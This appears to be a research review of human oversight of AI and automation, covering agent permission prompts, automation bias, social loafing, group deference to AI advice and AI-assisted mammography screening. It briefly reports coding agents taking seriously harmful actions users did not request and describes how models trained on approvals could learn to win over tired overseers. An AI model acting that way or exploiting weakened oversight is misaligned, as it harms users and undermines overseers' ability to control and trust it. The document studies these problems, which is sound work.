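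Evidence from actual use also favours the filter, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users of the two modes may have had different tasks, and flagged sessions aren't a sample of ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

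Users also need a way to know what a filter will allow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in transparency and user control. An organisation could estimate how often its own filter wrongly clears actions by having someone examine a random sample of the actions the filter cleared.

### Whether agents wear out their overseers

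Mitchell and colleagues argue that the number of prompts is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than its user can read, so the user approves actions with less thought. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. If developers then train a model on these approvals, they may reward it for confident summaries that tired people accept.

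The experiment with the paid testers supports the first part of this argument. The evidence for a loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI and automation, including a study of essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility. Users may also change how they oversee an agent rather than stop overseeing it. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

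Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a page. Their proposals include regular breaks, rotation between tasks, practice without AI, and planted errors that show when a reviewer's attention has slipped.

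They also propose that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from the approval. At a permission prompt, the reviewer is usually the person waiting for the task to finish. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues required an additional human review for high-risk changes, which can bring in someone with less interest in a quick approval. But if this second reviewer sees only the finished code, they won't know if the agent read a password file along the way. Only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing the agent's actions, so the second reviewer may have no record to check.

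## Flight crews and groups of three: experiments on adding people

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can notice what the other misses. Psychologists have tested whether a second person also helps when the mistake comes from an automated aid. In most of these experiments, the researchers decide in advance when the aid will fail, so they can count how many of its errors people catch.

### One or two operators in a flight simulation

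*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, which funded the work, describes an experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle aligned with the symbol for their aircraft, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge moved into its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. Over four simulated flights, it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, for instance by reporting a gauge in the red zone when it wasn't. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right, so they could detect every failure by checking another part of the screen.

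In each pair, one student was the pilot and the other the co-pilot. Both had to monitor the gauges and the map, but only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

The students received one of three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and the second group learned that they had to. The third group also had to check every instruction, and learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

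Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt significantly affected either kind of error. Taken together, solo students and pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Only the training had an effect, and it only affected how often students followed the wrong instructions.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
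| Students could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students learned about automation bias | 2.59 |

The difference between the first two groups was not significant. Even the students who had learned about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else. A wrong instruction gives people a reason to look at the gauge, but nothing prompts them to look when the aid fails to announce an event.

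An experiment can find "no significant difference" because it was too small. If the two members of a pair had erred independently, and either could have stopped a mistake, pairs would have followed about 1.8 wrong instructions instead of 3.25. The experiment would very probably have detected a drop of that size, given the number of participants and how much their scores varied, but it could easily have missed a drop of half an error. The result is therefore strong evidence against the full benefit of independence, but only weak evidence against a small benefit.

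An earlier experiment in the same report suggests why a partner helped so little. Eighty students worked alone in the same simulation, half with the aid and half without it. Of six test events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while those without it missed 0.18. The events were easy to see, but students with the aid had stopped looking for them. They still responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 out of 100, compared with 83.7) because the aid was usually right. In the crew experiment, both students relied on the same aid, which is a likely source of correlated errors. A co-pilot who watched the gauges without the aid might have noticed nearly all the events it missed.

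The pairs also had little chance to correct each other. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so the co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice the problem and tell the pilot within that time. The pilot then had to believe the co-pilot over the aid. But analysts on a loan panel have hours to read the file, and they each vote separately. The experiment tested shared monitoring under time pressure, so its result may not apply to blind votes.

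*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal version of the crew study, reports the same result. A parallel experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center used professional pilots, who remained prone to automation bias when they flew in pairs. Experience evidently doesn't make a crew immune. But no pilots flew alone for comparison, so the experiment can't show what the second pilot added.

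### Working less because someone else is watching

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as when working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen. The students in the flight simulation may have loafed too, but nobody recorded how often each student looked at the gauges.

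In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this effort directly. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system reported the state of each reaction chamber and the action it was about to take. To check a report, a participant had to click on two readings, so the computer could count every full check. Some participants worked alone. Others learned that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's combined result would count. A partition separated the partners, and they weren't allowed to talk.

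People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, or 78%. Those with a partner checked 85, or 59%. Counting every report that either partner checked, the pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people checking independently, each as carefully as the solo workers, would have covered about 137. The pairs did best at the start. Over the 48 minutes, people with partners began checking slightly less often, while solo workers began checking slightly more often.

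The number of participants was small, so pairs may still have a modest advantage. But surprisingly little loafing cancels the benefit of a second careful person. If one person alone checks 78% of reports, a pair does no better once each member's rate falls to 53%, assuming that they choose independently which reports to check. The partners in the experiment were close to that rate. Less careful reviewers, such as those in the earlier loan example who each caught 40% of errors, have more to gain from a second reviewer.

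Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan, who assumed that loafing cuts each person's reliability by about 15% with every person added to a crew. Under that assumption, crews of two or three would still be more reliable than one person, but larger crews would eventually be less reliable.

Expecting individual feedback seems to be effective against loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments with a similar task. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and even the combined results of two partners were no better than one person's. But when participants expected to learn their individual results, they checked about as often as solo workers, and pairs found more failures than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found less loafing when people expected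 individual feedback.

A bank could apply this by telling each analyst that it will compare their own votes, not just the panel's decision, with what later comes to light. Recording names beside votes probably isn't enough if nobody ever checks whether each person's approval was right. The experiments lasted only one session, and the promise of feedback may lose its effect if months pass without any.

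### Groups that discuss an AI recommendation

On many panels, people talk to each other before they decide. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups recruited online. They planned groups of three, but dropouts left 49 groups of three and 43 pairs.

Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw a short profile of the defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that several US states have used. Group members discussed each case in a text chat and had to agree on an answer. After practice cases that revealed the true outcome, everyone judged six test cases and earned a 40-cent bonus for each correct answer.

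| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI predictions rejected (catch rate) | 47% | 32% |
| Correct AI predictions rejected (false rejection rate) | 37% | 24% |
| Right decisions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and both differences were statistically significant. The small difference in accuracy was not significant. COMPAS was right in 56.7% of the cases from which the researchers drew the test, so a group could have done about as well by copying it every time.

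The groups don't seem to have been any better than individuals at recognising wrong predictions. Individuals rejected wrong predictions ten percentage points more often than correct ones, and groups rejected them eight points more often. Discussion mainly made people less willing to reject predictions, whether correct or wrong.

With a more accurate model, this reluctance could be mistaken for good judgement. If people kept the same two rates with a model that was right 90% of the time, groups would make 71.6% of decisions correctly and individuals 61.4%, even though groups would still catch about a third fewer errors. People would probably follow a better model more often, so these figures only illustrate the danger.

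Discussion had some benefits. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate when judging Black defendants than white ones, while for groups the gap was 1.8 points. The smaller gap is notable because COMPAS more often wrongly labels Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the AI.

The participants had no legal training, didn't know each other and faced a difficult task. In a pilot study without the AI, people were right only 47.5% of the time. Experienced judges or loan analysts who trusted their own knowledge might have resisted the AI more.

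### When the AI breaks the tie

In the chat logs, many discussions began with the AI's prediction, so members argued about whether it was right before they had compared their own views. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this may have anchored the groups, keeping their judgements close to the first answer they considered. But people working alone also saw the prediction from the start, so anchoring explains the difference between them and the groups only if discussion made it stronger.

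The AI also served as a tiebreaker. In one group, one member thought a defendant charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another disagreed. A third wrote, "let's just go with the machine", and the first member gave up the argument. But a clear objection could still change the outcome. In another group, someone pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, as a juvenile, and the others agreed to overrule the AI.

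A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much tiebreaking could matter. Suppose that group members judge independently and reject predictions at the same rates as the individuals in the experiment, that groups of three follow their majority, and that pairs who disagree adopt the AI's prediction. Pairs would then reject 22% of wrong predictions and groups of three 46%. With the experiment's mix of pairs and threes, groups would reject 35% of wrong predictions and 23% of correct ones. The actual figures were 32% and 24%.

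Given this close match, settling ties in the AI's favour could account for most of the difference between groups and individuals, even if nobody made less effort or gave in to pressure. The match doesn't prove that the groups decided this way, because members' opinions were probably correlated and some people surely changed their minds during the discussion.

When the AI breaks ties between two reviewers, its prediction is rejected only if both people reject it. If a single veto were enough, the same two people would reject 72% of wrong predictions, but also 60% of correct ones. An organisation should decide in advance what happens when reviewers disagree, because otherwise they may defer to the system they are supposed to check. The loan panel described earlier avoids this by sending disagreements between its two credit analysts to the head of credit.

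More varied groups may defer less to the AI. Chiang and colleagues compared 13 varied groups, whose members had weighed race and the seriousness of the charge very differently in an earlier test, with 79 more uniform groups. The varied groups followed the AI in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the others, but they were not significantly more accurate. With only 13 varied groups, this result is at most a reason for further study.

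### An artificial devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that the group has to examine it. When a person plays this role, colleagues may find the arguments unconvincing because the speaker doesn't believe them, and the speaker may worry about being unpopular. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

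They tested four versions of the devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups, including some groups without one. Two versions argued against the AI's prediction and two against the group's initial majority. One version of each kind raised three objections at the start, while the other joined the discussion and replied to what people wrote.

The task was again to predict reoffending, but with a different procedure. Members first made a private prediction, then saw the AI's, discussed the case and voted again. The majority in the final vote decided the group's prediction, so members no longer had to reach a consensus. The researchers had also excluded Black defendants with few previous offences from the model's training data. In the test, the model was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

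Only the devil's advocate that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The estimated gain was at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a decision in eight. The margin of error extended almost to zero gain, and with four versions tested, one result this weak could easily be due to chance. None of the four significantly changed how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, even for the defendants on whom the AI was least reliable.

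The successful version also had drawbacks. Its groups wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate, and members rated their teammates' information as less useful. They also rated their own performance lowest of any condition, although they were the most accurate. Some people found a devil's advocate's questions interesting, but others began to ignore it when it repeated itself or asked about facts that weren't in the profile.

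A devil's advocate of this kind objects to every AI prediction, right or wrong, so an objection alone is not evidence of an error. It can help only if its arguments are better when the AI is wrong. GPT-3.5 was given the same profile as the group but no information about the gap in the training data, which would have been the best reason for doubt. Chiang and colleagues suggest supplying such information in future. A current model might also find stronger arguments in the profile.

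Reviewers can also feel pressure to conform when several language models agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. Advice from three models led to more accurate decisions than advice from one, but five models brought no further gain. When the models largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

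The panels consisted of AI advisers with one human judge, so the study can't establish what a lone human dissenter achieves. It is more relevant to workflows where several models assess a draft before people see it. It is also another reason to show reviewers each model's finding, as Lár's triage node does.

### Which explanation fits

Social loafing is a reduction in effort. One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, the feeling that one is less answerable for an outcome because others share the task. People can also loaf because they expect a partner to do the checking, so more effort of their own would change nothing. Conformity means adjusting one's judgement to match other people's, either because they seem likely to be right or because disagreeing is unpleasant.

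The flight simulation can't separate these explanations. Perhaps both students looked at the gauges less often because they had a partner, or perhaps co-pilots noticed mistakes and didn't speak up. Or neither student may have influenced the other, and both trusted the aid at the same moments.

In the chemical plant experiment, partners couldn't see or hear each other, so conformity can't explain why they checked less. It is less clear whether they felt less responsible. People with a partner knew they weren't solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported about as much motivation and sense of liability as solo workers did. With 36 participants and a four-point questionnaire, the researchers could have missed a real difference. Or people may loaf without noticing it.

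People can shift responsibility to a machine even when they work alone. In Skitka's experiment with solo students, those who felt the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). A person working with an automated aid may therefore behave somewhat like a member of a crew, which could help explain why adding a second human made so little difference. But students who followed the aid for other reasons may have given this explanation afterwards.

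Chiang and colleagues asked participants in the 2023 experiment to divide credit and blame. After correct decisions, group members gave the AI more credit and themselves less than individuals did. After wrong decisions, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves or the AI. This is weak support for diffusion of responsibility, which matters most when something goes wrong. The researchers didn't measure how carefully each member read the profile, so group members may also have loafed.

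The cause matters because a remedy for one problem may not fix another. Blind votes prevent reviewers from copying each other, but the partners in the chemical plant already worked blind and still checked less. If groups tend to adopt the AI's answer when they disagree, an organisation can change the vote rule without changing anyone's motivation.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones. In an independent check, the second nurse might work out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up the syringe and say "five millilitres, right?" An approval screen that shows the AI's recommendation from the start primes every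 reviewer in a similar way.

Double-checking appears to have a modest benefit. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines given with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. The second nurse therefore prevented about 29% of errors, or one for roughly every 1,160 medicines. If the extra check took two minutes, preventing one error would take almost 39 hours of nursing time. That could be well worth it for chemotherapy, where a wrong dose can kill, but much less so for a vitamin tablet. The researchers who made the comparison questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically.

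*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar figure, a 30% lower risk of missed doses for prescriptions that staff had double-checked. The study was not a randomised trial, so these prescriptions may have differed from the others in other ways. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. Most of the comparisons in that review didn't define an independent check or investigate whether nurses carried one out, so they may mix careful second calculations with quick confirmations and could underestimate the effect of independent checks.

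Loafing is a risk in hospitals too. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of two physicians who calculate the same drug dose one after the other. Each may make less effort because the other is also doing the calculation. Nurses also face obstacles to double-checking that have little to do with motivation. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded workplaces and the lack of a second nurse, as well as a belief that the check is unnecessary.

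If a hospital requires double checks without providing enough staff, some checks may be signed for but not done. The review warns that a documented double check was not necessarily independent.

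## Breast screening: two readers and an AI

European breast screening programmes also have two people check the same mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The programmes learn about many of their mistakes, because a cancer that both readers miss may grow until a doctor diagnoses it. Some programmes now use AI for part of the reading, and two studies of this, one in Sweden and one in Germany, together cover more than half a million women.

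### Double reading and arbitration

In double reading, two trained readers, usually radiologists, each decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. If they disagree, many programmes use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group looks at the images and decides. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the consensus conference used in German screening. If either reader finds the images suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the programme recalls the woman only if the suspicion remains.

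*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures what a second reader adds, using 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers, who couldn't see the first opinion, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. The other 530 women had false alarms. Finding each additional cancer took about 1,200 second readings. The second readers caused six or seven false alarms for each cancer they added, compared with fewer than four for each cancer the first readers found.

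English screening shows a smaller gain. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports on a cohort in which only the second reader noticed 627 of 7,055 cancers (9%). These cancers were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm for the others, and more often confined to the milk ducts. Some such cancers would never have harmed the woman, and finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment. An extra detection therefore does not always help, just as an extra veto on a loan may block a good customer.

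### When the second reader can see the first opinion

In some English centres the software hides the first reader's opinion from the second, and in others it doesn't. Records of 1.1 million women screened there between 2012 and 2014 suggest that second readers who could see the first opinion copied some recalls, but not clearances. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed about 75% of the time if they could see that opinion and 70% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second recalled 2.3% of women either way.

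Centres that hid the first reader's opinion from the second recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (4.0% against 4.2%) and found about as many cancers. Recalls that both readers agree on often bypass arbitration, so if the second reader copies a mistaken recall, it can go through without further review. Part of the difference may have another cause, because first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and they gave their opinions before the second readers did.

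Hiding the first reader's opinion from the second mattered more in a Dutch comparison where any disagreement led to a recall. Screening found 83% of cancers when the opinion was hidden and 76% when it was visible, but false alarms were also higher, at 2.6% of women rather than 2.2%. When any disagreement leads to a recall, a second reader who defers to a colleague's clearance removes the woman's last chance of being recalled. How much it helps to hide the first opinion therefore depends on how the programme handles disagreements.

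### How MASAI divides the work

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

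In the study that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists read the images before turning these marks on. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that region. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

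The table combines the trial's detection results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with its final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

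| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer not recalled (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

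Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, so the drop in readings would save about 970 hours.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's target, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11, while radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light later than the two-year follow-up, or never. Earlier treatment may help some of these women, and others may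 be cases of overdiagnosis. (There was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.)

Much of the saving comes from choosing which examinations get a second reading. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the 7% with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. One in 14 women with that score had cancer. Radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7, so a second reader who examines everyone spends most of their time on examinations where cancer is rare.

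The comparison may slightly overstate the AI's relative performance, because second readers in the standard group could see the first reader's opinion. If hiding that opinion improves detection, as in the Dutch comparison, two blinded readers would have found more cancers.

### Why good totals don't score the radiologists

MASAI didn't measure whether radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes. Suppose two hospitals each screen 420 women with cancer, and the AI flags 340 of them and misses 80. At the first hospital, radiologists follow the AI every time, so they find 340 cancers. At the second, they wrongly dismiss 40 of the AI's correct flags but find 40 of the 80 cancers it missed, so they also find 340. Both hospitals have a sensitivity of 81%, close to MASAI's, but only the second hospital's radiologists caught any of the cancers the AI missed.

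MASAI also changed the number of readers, the scores they could see and the marks on the images all at once in the AI group, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from each change.

There is some evidence that the radiologists used their own judgement. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whom the software placed in the highest-risk group. They overruled the AI about 400 times, which helped to keep false alarms down. But overruling the AI corrected a mistake only if the woman was healthy, and the 400 would also include any real cancers that the radiologists dismissed.

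Hernström and colleagues wanted the AI to influence the radiologists, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". A low score was meant to make the reader less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make the reader look harder for a cancer. This works well when the score is right. But when a woman with cancer gets a low score, she has only one reader, who has just seen a score suggesting that she is probably healthy. The radiologist is then more likely to miss the same cancers as the AI.

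Invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, deserve watching. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 of them, compared with 40 in the standard group. The difference could easily be chance, and an earlier study didn't find that such cancers get lower scores. But if a future version of the software underrated them, the trial's overall detection rate could still look excellent.

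The gain in detection was 20% in the first report, which covered 80,000 women, and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps came to trust it more as they saw its flags confirmed. More trust improves results while the software stays accurate, but it could make radiologists less likely to notice a later fault.

### A German alert that comes after the first judgement

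In the German study, PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, two radiologists still read every mammogram, but each could choose to use a viewer with AI. The software labelled about 57% of examinations "normal". If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software ranked it among the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious region, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

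After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used AI. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's because the groups weren't randomly assigned. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations labelled "normal" and switched to other software for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this habit, and several checks supported their result, but other differences between the groups may remain. Some of the authors are from Vara, which makes the software.

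PRAIM recorded individual disagreements in more detail than MASAI. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077, or 48%. Consensus conferences then dismissed about half of the accepted cases. The remaining 541 women were recalled, and 204 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have noticed some of them.

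Here the AI checks the radiologist, so the 204 cancers are ones that radiologists missed and the AI caught. How often radiologists catch wrong alerts depends on the other 1,156 cases, in which they rejected the alert. Eisemann and colleagues say it is unknown whether those rejections were right and plan to examine them after two to three years of follow-up.

Corrections in the other direction were rare. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software had labelled "normal". To find them, they recalled 1,905 women with this label, about 95 for each cancer. If nobody had read these examinations, the AI group's advantage in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. On these examinations, two human readers added very little to the AI and raised many false alarms.

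Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination labelled "normal", 30 seconds on an unlabelled one and 99 seconds on one with an alert. Sixteen seconds may be enough to read a clear image, or radiologists may have trusted the label. The study couldn't time readings without AI, so it has no baseline for comparison.

### An AI in place of the second reader

AI can also replace the second reader, with people arbitrating if it disagrees with the remaining radiologist. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference within the margin of error.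 Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore raised detection by about 6%, less than the second human reader added in the Dutch and English figures.

Arbitration can introduce errors of its own, because arbiters may overrule a correct warning from the AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a 2026 study, replaced the second reader's opinion with an AI's in the records of 50,000 women from two centres of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Twenty-two readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases as they normally would. The final decisions were about as accurate as those of two human readers. The arbiters correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled apparently correct warnings for some women who developed cancer before or at the next screening.

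A high rejection count would hide this error. The researchers suggest that better explanations from the AI could help. They may be right, but persuasive explanations could also lead arbiters to accept more false alarms.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of a Google system on 115,973 older NHS mammograms. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the cut-off for a recall needed adjusting. A screening programme that replaces a reader with AI has to keep watching for such changes, because a wrong cut-off affects every woman screened, not just those whose mammograms a tired radiologist reads in one session.

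The average gain is also smaller than MASAI alone suggests. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with about a million examinations and found practically no difference between AI-supported reading and double reading in cancers found or women recalled. The studies used AI in several different ways, so we can't predict from the average how a particular arrangement will perform. Finding as many cancers with fewer readings would still be valuable where radiologists are scarce.

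A larger trial, called EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It tests whether software can replace the human second reader at 30 sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). There are no results yet. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

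### Experiments with wrong advice

Even before modern AI, researchers tested physicians with deliberately wrong advice, as in the flight simulations. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. In another early study, physicians read heart traces better with correct advice than with none, but far worse with wrong advice.

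Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how experience affects radiologists' automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

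| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was correct | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital watching them in normal operation would see little reason to prefer one over another. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to reach the right category, but even they were wrong more than half the time.

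These figures are also relevant to choosing a second reader. If two inexperienced radiologists erred independently, at least one would choose the right category in 36% of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 70% for two very experienced radiologists. But both readers would see the same suggestion, so the true figures would probably be lower. When the two disagreed, someone would still have to recognise which one was right.

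The experiment was artificial, since almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong and no patient's health depended on the answers. It therefore can't show how many cancers radiologists miss because of AI in a real programme, where software errs less often. It does show that readers who get good results with an accurate AI may have little ability to correct an inaccurate one.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

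A system can also become unreliable while people are using it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, examined this with heart sounds. Neely (2026) summarises it in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified recordings with help from an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual cues.

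The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that it had become worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. If each recording had only two possible labels, a physician who noticed that the AI was always wrong could have got every answer right by choosing the opposite label.

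The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so physicians had to overrule it to answer correctly, which means they rejected at least 58% of its wrong answers. By comparison, Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands at permission prompts. Part of the fall may also reflect the loss of useful help, since an AI that is right 90% of the time can raise a physician's accuracy above its unaided level. Separating this loss from harm done by the AI would require measuring the same physicians' accuracy on the same recordings without it.

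Neely lists other limits. The study took place in a laboratory and tested one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and most real systems don't fail so abruptly. The study presents its findings as initial evidence.

### Does it help to decide before seeing the AI?

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case when they might otherwise accept the first answer. One group in the heart-sound study worked this way, but according to Neely, the method didn't improve performance, and in the final block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

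Earlier research was more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people, including one in which participants decided first and could then revise their answer. People relied less on wrong recommendations with these designs than when they were just shown the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

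Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that among 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first may have made them more confident but no better at telling good advice from bad.

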